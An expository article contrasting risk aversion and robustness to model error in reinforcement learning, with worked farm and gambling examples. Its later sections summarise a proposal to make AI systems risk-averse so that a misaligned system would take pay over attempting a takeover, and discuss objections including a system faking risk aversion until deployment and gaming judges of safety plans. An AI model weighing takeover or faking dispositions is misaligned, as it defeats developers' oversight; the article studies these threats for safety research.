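# Caution and robustness in reinforcement learning: what planning for the worst case gives an agent

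## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes a series of actions and receives numerical rewards that depend on the results. The usual aim is the highest total reward on average. But an agent with a good average can still have occasional disasters, and it can calculate the average correctly only if it has the right probabilities. Researchers have therefore also built agents that plan for the worst case. These agents often act differently from ordinary ones, and the difference can have more than one explanation.

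Suppose an agent can bet on a coin at even money. It estimates that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so a one-dollar bet on heads earns 20 cents on average, and the agent bets. Its designer then switches it to planning for the worst case, and it stops betting. It may have become averse to risk, accepting the 60% estimate but refusing a 40% chance of losing. Or it may be guarding against a wrong estimate, and would bet at 60% if it could rule out a coin that really lands heads only 45% of the time. The record of bets alone can't show which explanation is right, but a further experiment would help. If the agent watched 100,000 flips and heads came up 60% of the time throughout, it should start betting again if it had been guarding against a wrong estimate, but not if it was averse to risk.

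Risk aversion means giving up some average reward for a narrower spread of results, or for better results in the bad cases, when the probabilities are known. Robustness to model error means still performing well when the true probabilities differ from the agent's estimate. People call both "caution", but the word fits risk aversion better, since a robust agent may still take large risks when it is confident in its estimate.

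### Markov decision processes

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. These probabilities are called the dynamics, or transition model. An agent seldom knows them exactly, and its best single estimate of them is called its nominal model.

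A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history and may pick actions at random. The simplest kind fixes one action for each state. In an ordinary finite MDP with known dynamics and discounted rewards, at least one policy of this kind is optimal.

Each run of a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their total,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

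where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two runs of the same policy can give quite different returns, because chance enters at every move. Usage varies on this point: García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define "return" as the average over runs. Once risk matters, it is safer to call the random total of one run the return, and its average the expected return.

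The value function v gives the expected return from each state. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

in which the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over chance, with the best available action.

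A farm makes a convenient example. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, treats pest control as an MDP in which the states include the pest population and the weather, the actions are doses of pesticide, and the reward is the crop yield minus the pesticide bill. Cut this down to one season, with invented figures in thousands of dollars. The farmer will sell the field next spring, for 20 if it is clean and for 10 if it is infested. Spraying lightly earns 3 this season and leaves the field clean with probability 0.5. Spraying heavily costs more, so it earns only 1, but it leaves the field clean with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9 the calculation is:

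- light: 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10) = 16.5
- heavy: 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10) = 17.2

Heavy spraying is the best action, so the value of the present state is 17.2. Computing a state's value from its successors' values in this way is called a backup. In a longer problem the later values are unknown too, so the standard procedure, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeats the backup at every state until the values converge.

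The figure of 17.2 is an average of two possible returns. A farmer who sprays heavily gets 19 if the field comes out clean and 10 if it does not. The average also depends on the 0.8 probability of a clean field, which is an estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, heavy spraying is worth 16.3, and light spraying would have been the better choice.

### Risk and model uncertainty

Risk is the chance of getting 10 instead of 19 when the farmer knows the odds. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether those odds are 0.8 or 0.7. In Petrik's version of the farm, the risk comes from the weather, and the model uncertainty is about how the pests respond to the pesticide.

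Suppose one coin has landed heads in 60,000 of 100,000 tosses, and a second has landed heads in six of ten. An agent that must give each coin a single probability might choose 0.6 for both, and if it cares only about expected return, it will treat a single bet on either coin the same way. But the evidence about the second coin is thin, because a coin that lands heads 45 per cent of the time produces six or more heads in ten tosses about one time in four.

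Suppose the agent now bets one dollar on heads a thousand times. With the well-tested coin it gains 200 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of about 31, so repetition makes an overall loss almost impossible. If the drawer coin actually lands heads 45 per cent of the time, the same bets lose 100 dollars on average, and repetition makes the loss more certain. Tossing the drawer coin more before betting helps, but more tosses of the well-tested coin don't help an agent that has to make one large bet on it.

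Variability in the event itself is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge about the event is called epistemic uncertainty. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) separates the two by the effect of more data, which reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. He also gives an example of why someone might not choose by the average outcome alone. An aggressive treatment may have the best outcome for most patients but harm a minority, and a patient may reasonably prefer a milder one even if doctors know the odds perfectly. García and Fernández call the same two kinds "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty.

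Economists talk about risk and ambiguity, and Hansen and Sargent add a third term, misspecification, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each model on a list of candidates deserves. Misspecification is the possibility that the models on the list are wrong. A draft of the paper makes a related distinction between doubts about priors (the weights an agent starts with) and doubts about likelihoods (the probabilities a model gives to the data). For the drawer coin, not knowing whether the bias is 0.45 or 0.6 is ambiguity. If someone swaps the coin between tosses, an agent that has only considered coins of fixed bias has a misspecified model, and reweighting those biases won't fix it.

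### Two meanings of "worst case"

Both kinds of uncertainty have a worst case, and researchers often use the same phrase for each. García and Fernández define the two separately but group them under the heading "worst-case criterion".

Worst-outcome planning judges a policy by the worst run that has any chance of happening:

max over π, min over ω, of R(π, ω)

Here π is a policy and ω is a run that can occur under it. García and Fernández illustrate the criterion with an example from Heger, who worked on it in the 1990s. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ. Another returns 310 + 2γ every time. An ordinary agent takes the first because its expected return is one unit higher, while a worst-outcome planner takes the second because its worst return is 266 units higher. Most people would probably agree with the worst-outcome planner here, but it would make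 the same choice if the bad run had a probability of one in a billion, because the formula doesn't include probabilities. Petrik calls the criterion simple but overly conservative. There are many milder ways to be risk-averse, such as averaging over the worst tenth of cases.

Worst-model planning keeps the probabilities. The agent holds a collection of transition models that it treats as possible, called an uncertainty set, and judges a policy by its expected return under the least favourable of them:

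max over π, min over p in the set, of E[R | π, p]

An MDP with this objective is a robust MDP. The minimum now ranges over models, and within each model the agent still takes a plain average. Rigter concludes that the objective is averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. It suits a policy that will run many times, because luck then evens out, but it ignores how badly any single run might go. It can also be too conservative, because a policy that does poorly under one far-fetched model in the set can get a low score even if it does well under all the others.

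The two criteria disagree in the farm example. Suppose the farmer thinks the probability that the field ends up clean is between 0.45 and 0.55 with light spraying, and between 0.7 and 0.9 with heavy spraying.

| | Expected return, nominal model | Worst outcome | Expected return, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light spraying | 16.5 | 12 | 16.05 |
| Heavy spraying | 17.2 | 10 | 16.3 |

Worst-outcome planning switches to light spraying, because an infested field is better after a cheap treatment than after an expensive one. Worst-model planning stays with heavy spraying. But if the lower end of the range for heavy spraying drops from 0.7 to 0.6, its worst-model value falls to 15.4, and both planners spray lightly. Anyone watching the farm would see the same switch in both cases. If field trials then put the figure firmly back at 0.8, the worst-model planner would return to heavy spraying,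 while the worst-outcome planner would continue to spray lightly.

Much of the disagreement about worst-case planning comes from mixing up these meanings. A familiar objection is that in the worst case a person has a fatal stroke within the minute whatever they do, so the worst case gives no reason to choose one action over another. This is a fair objection to worst-outcome planning, but it doesn't apply to worst-model planning if every model in the set gives the stroke a suitably small probability, because the agent then still has plenty to choose between. The opposite mistake is to expect a robust agent to turn down a wild bet. A worst-model planner takes the bet if the odds are known and the average is favourable.

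### The rules of the gambler's problem

The farm example has too few decisions to test much. Researchers who want a small task with more decisions can use the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise in reinforcement learning.

A gambler starts with between 1 and 99 dollars and wants to reach 100. Before each coin toss, the gambler chooses a stake in whole dollars, which can't exceed the current balance or the amount still needed to reach 100. With 30 dollars the largest stake is 30, and with 80 dollars it is 20. The gambler wins the stake on heads and loses it on tails. The game ends when the balance reaches 0 or 100 dollars.

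In the MDP, the state is the gambler's balance and the action is the stake. The reward is 1 for the step that reaches 100 dollars and 0 for every other step, with no discounting (γ = 1). The return of a finished game is therefore 1 or 0, so the value function, which is the average return, gives the probability of reaching the goal. Money itself earns no reward, so a drop from 90 dollars to 80 matters only if it changes the chance of reaching 100.

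The dynamics depend on only one number, the probability of heads. An agent that knows this number faces only risk, while one that knows only a range for it, such as 0.35 to 0.45, also faces model uncertainty. That range can serve as the agent's uncertainty set. An experimenter can therefore change either kind of uncertainty without changing the rest of the task.

### Why the distinction matters for AI safety

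Some safety researchers want AI systems to avoid gambles, and others want systems that can cope when their model of the world is wrong. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues for the first aim. It proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The paper is concerned with a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, that is considering whether to try to seize control. Suppose the system's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off quickly as w grows, and that it estimates a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would succeed and a 51 per cent chance that its developers would honour a promised payment. Forethought calculates that an offer of about 394 dollars would then be enough to make it cooperate,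 whereas a system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would require more than half the universe.

The calculation uses the system's own probability estimates, which may be wrong. Forethought accepts that no deal is possible with a system that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. If a system believes that a takeover has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding and the payment a 51 per cent chance of arriving, no sum will buy its cooperation, even if the takeover would almost certainly fail.

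Aryal (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describes one way misplaced confidence can arise. Classical methods assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. But people, institutions and other AI agents may anticipate what the agent will do, and then the true environment may match none of the models the agent considers. A Bayesian agent, which shifts its belief among these models as evidence comes in, can then become confident in a wrong one. Risk aversion offers little protection in this case, because the agent does not recognise that it is taking a risk.

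Robustness does little to make a takeover unattractive. Suppose the system that values resources in proportion to their amount is certain it will receive the resources it is promised. If its models put the chance of a successful takeover between 40 and 60 per cent, and it plans for the worst of them, it will count the chance as 40 per cent. The smallest share of the universe it would accept instead of attempting a takeover will then fall from half to two fifths.

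## Caution: disliking risk when the odds are known

Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles and knows the exact odds of both. The narrow gamble pays 40 or 60 dollars with equal probability. The wide gamble pays nothing with probability 0.1, 50 dollars with probability 0.8 and 100 dollars with probability 0.1. Both pay 50 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average, has no reason to prefer either.

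An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure sum it considers exactly as good as the gamble. The agent is risk-averse if this sum is never above a gamble's average payout and is below it for some gambles. For example, an agent that considers 45 dollars in cash as good as a gamble paying 50 dollars on average would give up 5 dollars of average return to avoid the risk.

### Four ways to score a gamble

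Economists usually describe risk aversion with a concave utility function u, which rises more and more slowly as money increases. The agent maximises average utility, and a gamble's certainty equivalent is the amount of money whose utility equals the gamble's average utility. With u(x) = √x, the wide gamble has an average utility of 0.8 × √50 + 0.1 × √100 = 6.66, so its certainty equivalent is 44.3 dollars. The narrow gamble's is 49.5 dollars.

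A simpler score subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[X] − λ · Var[X]

The variances are 100 for the narrow gamble and 500 for the wide one, so with λ = 0.005 the scores are 49.5 and 47.5. But, as Petrik points out, variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. A free ticket with an even chance of paying 1,000 dollars or nothing scores 500 − 1,250 = −750, so the agent would turn it down even though it couldn't lose money by accepting.

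Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. It is the average over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α[X] = max over z of ( z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α )

For the wide gamble with α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases is the tenth that pay nothing plus another tenth that pay 50, so the CVaR is 25. Petrik warns against the common shortcut of averaging all outcomes up to the α-quantile. Here the quantile is 50, so the shortcut would include every case that pays 50 and give 44.4.

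Entropic risk uses an exponential to weight bad outcomes more heavily:

ERM_β[X] = −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)]

This score is the certainty equivalent of an agent with utility 1 − e^(−βx), and for small β it is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the score by exactly that sum, so the agent makes the same choices whether rich or poor. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The square-root agent, by contrast, becomes less cautious as it gets richer. With 10,000 dollars already in the bank, it would value the wide gamble at only about a cent less than the gamble's average.

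| Score | Narrow gamble | Wide gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 50 |
| Square-root utility | 49.5 | 44.3 |
| Average minus 0.005 × variance | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 40 | 25 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 40 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 45.7 | 22.5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 40.7 | 2.3 |
| Worst outcome | 40 | 0 |

No score ranks the wide gamble higher, but the gap between the two gambles varies a good deal from score to score, and CVaR at α = 0.5 gives them the same value. Both CVaR and entropic risk can also be written as a worst case over probability models, though the agent here is certain of its model.

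CVaR is now used to train language models, where the bad tail consists of rare, severely harmful answers. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that lets the user choose the degree of risk aversion when running it, whereas earlier methods fixed it during training. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes a similar design for reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes α as an input.

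### Worst-outcome planning as the extreme case

In the table's lower rows for CVaR and entropic risk, the scores approach the worst outcome. The CVaR score equals the worst outcome once α is no larger than that outcome's probability, because the worst fraction α then contains nothing else.

Entropic risk gets there gradually, and the formula shows what happens to the probabilities on the way. Let the worst outcome be m, with probability p. The average of e^(−βX) is then at least p · e^(−βm), which gives

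ERM_β[X] ≤ m + ln(1/p) / β

This bound holds however large the other prizes are. With β = 1 per dollar, a one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing caps the value of a gamble at 13.8 dollars. The bound depends on the probability p only through its logarithm, and as β grows that term shrinks to zero, leaving only m.

What remains is worst-outcome planning, which refuses any action with a remote bad result if some alternative has a slightly better worst result.

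Heger turned this criterion into a learning algorithm in 1994. It modifies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate a little towards what the agent has just observed, so the estimates settle near averages. *SQT* (2024) gives pseudocode for Heger's version in terms of costs, where lower is better:

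Q(s, a) ← max[ Q(s, a), c + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is the cost the agent has just incurred and s′ is the state it has reached. The inner minimum is there because the agent will choose the lowest-cost action next. The outer maximum keeps the higher of the old estimate and the new one, so an estimate can rise but never fall. If an action ends the game at a cost of 1 on 9,999 tries and 500 on the next, its entry is 1 until the last try, then becomes 500 and stays there. The learner doesn't need to track how often each outcome occurs, but its estimates reflect only the costs it has already encountered.

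*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a milder variant, also due to Heger, in which extremely rare outcomes have no effect. CVaR approaches the worst outcome as α goes to zero, but in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learning guarantees for CVaR applied at each step depend on 1/α, which then grows without limit, so worst-outcome learning needs its own algorithm.

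### One score for the whole run, or one at every step

When a task has several steps, the agent can apply its risk measure once to the return of the whole run, which is called a static risk measure, or at every step to the value of what comes next, which is called a nested risk measure. The two agree for ordinary averages, because an average of averages is the overall average, but they can disagree for CVaR. An agent using static CVaR may also abandon its own plan partway through.

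An agent that uses CVaR with α = 0.5 maximizes the average outcome in the worse half of cases. Suppose it plays a game that starts with a fair coin toss. Heads pays 100 dollars and ends the game. After tails, the agent chooses between 40 dollars for sure and a second toss for 100 dollars or nothing.

| Choice after tails | CVaR of the whole return, before the first toss | CVaR of what remains, after tails |
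|---|---|---|
| Take 40 dollars | 40 | 40 |
| Toss again | 50 | 0 |

Before the first toss, the agent plans to toss again. A return of zero then has probability 0.25, and the worse half of cases averages 50 dollars. But if the first toss comes up tails, the agent considers only the cases that remain. The worse half of those now averages zero dollars for a second toss, so the agent takes the 40 dollars instead.

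The agent changes its mind even though it had already allowed for tails. At the start, tails is the worse half of cases, so the agent averages over everything that can happen after tails and is, in effect, risk-neutral there. Once tails has come up, it applies α = 0.5 again, now only to the outcomes that remain, and becomes risk-averse. Economists call this time inconsistency. Measured from the start, the change lowers the agent's CVaR from 50 to 40.

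One remedy is to carry the risk level along as part of the state, so that the agent remembers after tails that it should now use α = 1. Petrik lists this among the ways to make static objectives computable. Another is to use the nested measure from the start:

v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[v(s′)] )

The nested agent values the state after tails at 40, plans to take the money, and takes it. It is always consistent, but its scores are hard to interpret. Nested CVaR values a 75 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of nothing at 50 if the outcome depends on a single draw, but at zero if two tosses produce the same odds, as in the plan to toss again. This happens because the risk aversion compounds with every step. In a comparison Petrik reports on five small test problems, nested CVaR did worse than risk-neutral planning on all five, as judged by a static tail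 measure.

Learning to optimise nested measures also gets harder over long horizons. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) bounds how much a learner loses compared with the best policy, for a special class of nested measures. The bound contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps and N is at least 2, so for a ten-step task the factor is at least 512.

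Entropic risk avoids the conflict, because applying it step by step gives the same answer as applying it once. In the coin example with β = 0.01, the second toss is worth 38 dollars after tails, so the agent would rather have 40 dollars, and it would have made the same choice before the first toss. With discounting, the agent has to use a smaller β at each later step, so it becomes less risk-averse over time. The measure also depends on units, so an agent with β = 0.01 for rewards in dollars needs β = 0.0001 for the same rewards in cents.

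This consistency has a drawback. Suppose an agent can take either 100 independent gambles, each with an even chance of paying 100 dollars or nothing, or 4,000 dollars in cash, which is 40 dollars per gamble. The gambles pay more than the cash about 97 per cent of the time. The square-root agent would take 40 dollars over a single gamble, but it accepts all 100 gambles together. The entropic agent values each gamble at 38 dollars however many there are, so it still takes the cash.

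### Behaviour that only looks like risk aversion

People also call an agent cautious when it bets small amounts, avoids steps it can't undo, or stops to ask for help, but an agent can do any of these without disliking risk.

An agent that maximizes only its average return may still bet small amounts, because losing its money now would shut it out of good bets later. Long-run growth is a separate reason to bet a fixed fraction of one's wealth. A risk-averse agent may place a large bet if doing so reduces its overall risk. For example, a farmer who puts a large sum on a contract that pays out when the harvest fails makes their total income vary less.

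An agent may delay an irreversible step without being averse to risk. Suppose a project will earn 20 or lose 10 with equal probability, and nobody can cancel it once it has started. Starting now is worth 5 on average. If waiting a month costs 1 and reveals which case holds, waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9, so a risk-neutral agent will wait. But a risk-averse agent may prefer an irreversible step, such as selling a field today at a fixed price. Some researchers define risk by the states an agent enters. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines it as the chance of entering an unsafe state, such as a crash, regardless of the return's variance or worst value.

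Asking an expert for help, like waiting for more information, is useful when what the agent learns might change its decision. If the agent knows that a coin is fair and the expert can't predict the toss, asking won't help, however much the agent dislikes risk. Frequent questions are therefore better evidence that the agent doubts its model than that it dislikes risk.

### The proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

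Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over an AI system's own wealth, meaning money, computing time and other resources that the system could spend on whatever it values. Its standard example uses β = 0.01 per dollar. Most of the methods above instead concern the reward signal that an algorithm maximises.

The payments can be so small because of the bound for entropic risk. A gamble with an even chance of leaving the system with nothing is worth at most 69 dollars to it, even if the gamble is an attempt to take over the universe. If the system puts the chance of a successful takeover at p and the chance of receiving its promised payment at q, the payment has to exceed −100 · ln(1 − p/q) dollars. With p at 50 per cent and q at 90 per cent, that is 81 dollars. If q falls to 51 per cent, it is the 394 dollars mentioned earlier, which could be paid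 as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Forethought prefers constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other kinds partly because it doesn't weaken as wealth grows, so saving its wages doesn't make a system more willing to risk rebelling. Trainers can also check each choice between gambles without knowing what the system already owns. Repetition doesn't change a CARA agent's choices, so expecting many similar gambles gives it no reason to act as if it were risk-neutral. Forethought also argues that risk aversion needn't make the system less useful, because employers can design bonuses around it, as hedge funds do for traders who are cautious with their own money.

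The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. With β ten thousand times smaller, the system is almost indifferent between 1,000 dollars for sure and a 50 per cent chance of 2,001, but it would still cooperate for about 3.94 million dollars on the same terms that required 394 dollars before. A system that is too risk-averse, however, might steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than wait for a larger but less certain wage.

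Unlikely catastrophes are harder to deal with. Forethought imagines a system that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and shows that it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A system with the same attitude to human welfare might disobey instructions that carried even a small risk of disaster. Forethought advises against combining CARA with a goal of unconstrained welfare maximisation, and recommends relying on payments that would let the system soften a catastrophe if one occurred.

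Forethought's main doubt is whether the training would generalise. Developers can train a system on gambles below 1,000 dollars and test it on gambles up to 100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to seize control. A system with large ambitions might also fake risk aversion until it was deployed. The training might still work, because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately and may be quick to learn, and because many different goals and degrees of risk aversion would be good enough.

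Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested part of this on four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of a CARA character with β = 0.01 and trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had the description in its prompt. They trained on open-ended situations and saved menus of gambles with stated probabilities for the test. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the Forethought paper with William MacAskill, also co-wrote this paper.

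The team also compared its method with models trained directly on such menus, and changed the format of the questions, for instance by placing the choice within a longer task. The results were mixed. Across four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for the comparison models. On the two Gemma models, the comparison models did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question designed to check its calibration. All four models also came to favour quick rewards more strongly. The experiments involved no real money and gave the models no opportunity to rebel.

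One of the test questions shows how extreme β = 0.01 becomes at high stakes. Option a has a 14 per cent chance of losing 70,000 dollars and otherwise wins 28,000. Option b has a 22 per cent chance of the same loss and otherwise wins 890,000. A CARA agent chooses option a, although its average payoff is about 14,000 dollars and option b's is about 679,000. The entropic formula values both options at close to a certain loss of 70,000 dollars, with option a ahead by only 45 dollars. At this scale the agent looks almost only at the worst outcome, and when two options share the same worst outcome, it chooses the one where that outcome is less likely.

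The question also includes all the probabilities, so the answer doesn't show what a model does when its own estimates are wrong. Forethought suggests varying the training so that the model sometimes has to estimate the odds. A bad choice could then come from the wrong attitude to risk or from a wrong estimate, and the trainers would need to know the model's estimate to tell which.

Critics also object that a bold misaligned system might be safer than a risk-averse one, because it would attempt a takeover early, fail, and provide clear evidence of the danger, while a risk-averse system might wait until its chances were good. Defenders reply that even a risk-neutral system would not attempt a takeover without a real chance of success, and that developers could get evidence more safely by paying a risk-averse system to reveal its goals. The critics answer that people would take a failed takeover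 far more seriously than a system revealing its goals in a laboratory. That seems right, but it is a reason to run controlled experiments on bold systems and only a weak reason to deploy them.

Training might also produce a system too wary to accept any deal. The usual answer is that a risk-averse system will take an easy 1,000 dollars. This assumes that the system has learned the intended attitude to resources and not a general habit of holding back, and only experiments can show which it has learned.

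Another objection is that a system strongly averse to bad outcomes may see its developers as a permanent threat, since they could cut off its wages at any time, and may decide that taking control is the safest course. Defenders point out that under CARA nearly all the value lies in the next few hundred dollars, so a threat that might materialise years from now matters little compared with this month's wage. None of this restrains a system that is sure it would succeed in taking control, but Forethought hopes that weaker systems will have helped with alignment before such a system exists.

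Critics also doubt that payment can buy good work on problems whose solutions nobody can check. A system that gets paid when people like its safety plan has a reason to write one they will like, whether or not it is good. Defenders propose paying a basic wage for following instructions, regardless of what people think of the plan, and a bonus years later, once people can judge the work. The system then has a reason to give good advice, provided it believes that the developers will still be around to pay and will be able to tell whether the advice was good.

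## Robustness: planning when the model may be wrong

A risk-averse agent works with whatever probabilities it has. If a farmer calculates the CVaR of heavy spraying from a 0.8 chance of success and the true chance is 0.6, the CVaR will be wrong, just as the average would be. In a robust MDP, the agent guards against such errors by planning for the worst model in a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set.

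Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper and their modern form to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Researchers often describe the calculation as a game in which the agent announces a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the model in the set that is worst for that policy. The adversary is only a way of picturing the minimum, and the method doesn't assume the real environment is hostile.

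### One robust backup

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the agent treats as possible after taking action a in state s.

Suppose the farmer's field can now end up in a third condition, with ruined soil, in which case it sells for nothing. This has never happened on the farm, so the nominal model gives it probability zero. A clean field still sells for 20 and an infested one for 10. The farmer lets the adversary move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Moving it from "clean" to "ruined" does the most damage, so the backup is:

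- light: 3 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 14.7
- heavy: 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 15.4

Both values are 1.8 lower than under the nominal model, so heavy spraying still has the higher value. The ranking can change if the farmer knows less about one treatment than the other. For example, heavy spraying might be new and need an allowance of 0.2, while years of experience with light spraying justify only 0.05. Heavy spraying is then worth 13.6 and light spraying 15.6, so the farmer switches to light spraying because its effects are better known.

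In a longer problem the agent repeats the backup at every state, as in ordinary value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below one per cent of its starting size within 44 sweeps.

### Four ways to draw the set

Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution p within some distance, the radius, of the nominal distribution q. Four distances are common:

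- Total variation is ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, the amount of probability that has to move to turn q into p. The farmer's allowance of 0.1 was a total-variation radius.
- Chi-square is Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))² / q(s′).
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is Σ p(s′) · ln(p(s′) / q(s′)).
- Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moves. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved, and it needs a measure of how far apart the states are.

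Chi-square and KL both become infinite if p gives any probability to a state where q gives none. A set built with either of them therefore never contains a new transition, however large its radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can contain new transitions. (Some authors swap p and q in the chi-square and KL formulas. The sets can then contain new transitions but can't remove existing ones.)

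The table shows each distance applied to heavy spraying. Each radius is just large enough to allow a model with a 0.7 chance of a clean field and a 0.3 chance of an infested one. For the Wasserstein distance, suppose that clean and infested fields are 1 unit apart, infested and ruined fields are 3 apart, and clean and ruined fields are 4 apart.

| Distance | Radius | Can the set include ruined soil? | Worst-model value |
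|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | Yes | 15.4 |
| Chi-square | 0.0625 | No | 16.3 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.028 | No | 16.3 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | Yes | 16.3 |

The Wasserstein set contains models with ruined soil, but they aren't the worst ones, because moving probability from clean to ruined uses four times as much of the radius as moving it from clean to infested and does only twice the damage. If all three conditions were 1 unit apart, Wasserstein distance would equal total variation and the value would be 15.4.

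These differences matter most when the nominal model comes from a short record. If heavy spraying ruined the soil one year in ten, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of ten seasons without an accident. A KL set centred on a model estimated from that record would exclude the accident. The designer can avoid this by giving every conceivable transition a small nominal probability. Total variation has the opposite fault, because its sets can include impossible transitions. In the gambler's problem, a total-variation set over next balances includes models in which losing a one-dollar bet wipes out a fifty-dollar balance. The designer has to restrict the set to transitions that the rules of the game allow.

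If a chi-square or KL set is large enough, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome that has nonzero probability under the nominal model. For heavy spraying, this happens at a KL radius of ln 5 (about 1.61), and the agent then values the action at 10, as a worst-outcome planner would. Some robust calculations also match risk measures exactly at smaller radii.

### Rectangularity

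The robust backup finds a separate worst distribution for each state and action. It gives the right answer only if the adversary is free to combine those choices, and this assumption is called rectangularity. Grand-Clément distinguishes two versions. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

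Suppose there is a dollar behind one of two doors, and the agent doesn't know which. In the s-rectangular version, the adversary must put the dollar behind one of the doors, so an agent that picks a door at random gets it half the time. In the sa-rectangular version, the adversary chooses what is behind each door separately and can leave both empty, so the agent gets nothing whichever door it picks. The s-rectangular adversary in effect moves before seeing which door the agent picks, and the sa-rectangular adversary moves afterwards. This is why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, while an sa-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

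Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the agent can solve a small problem for each state, and the solutions are guaranteed to fit together into a single permitted model. Without it, the worst model for one state may conflict with the worst model for another, so the agent has to search over whole models. Even checking whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number is then NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Grand-Clément also proves the converse result that a closed, convex set of models must be s-rectangular if the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for it whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting state.

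The drawback of a rectangular adversary is that it can make separate errors where the real errors are shared. Suppose a farmer plants a hill field this year and a valley field next year. The hill field earns 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and the valley field does the reverse. The chance of a wet year is the same in both years, but the farmer knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is 10 whatever the chance is, because a change that lowers one field's expected earnings raises the other's by the same amount. A rectangular adversary uses 0.3 for the hill field and 0.7 for the valley field, so each field is valued at 3, for a total of 6. If someone offers the farmer a total of 8 to rent both fields, a rectangular planner accepts, even though farming them would earn 10 in expectation.

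Assuming rectangularity does not change the worst case if the same error is worst everywhere, as when a weak pesticide makes the outcome worse in every state. It is also the right assumption if the chance of rain can change between the two years. Grand-Clément shows that when the adversary may choose again at every step, after seeing the current state, any set gives the same result as the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it.

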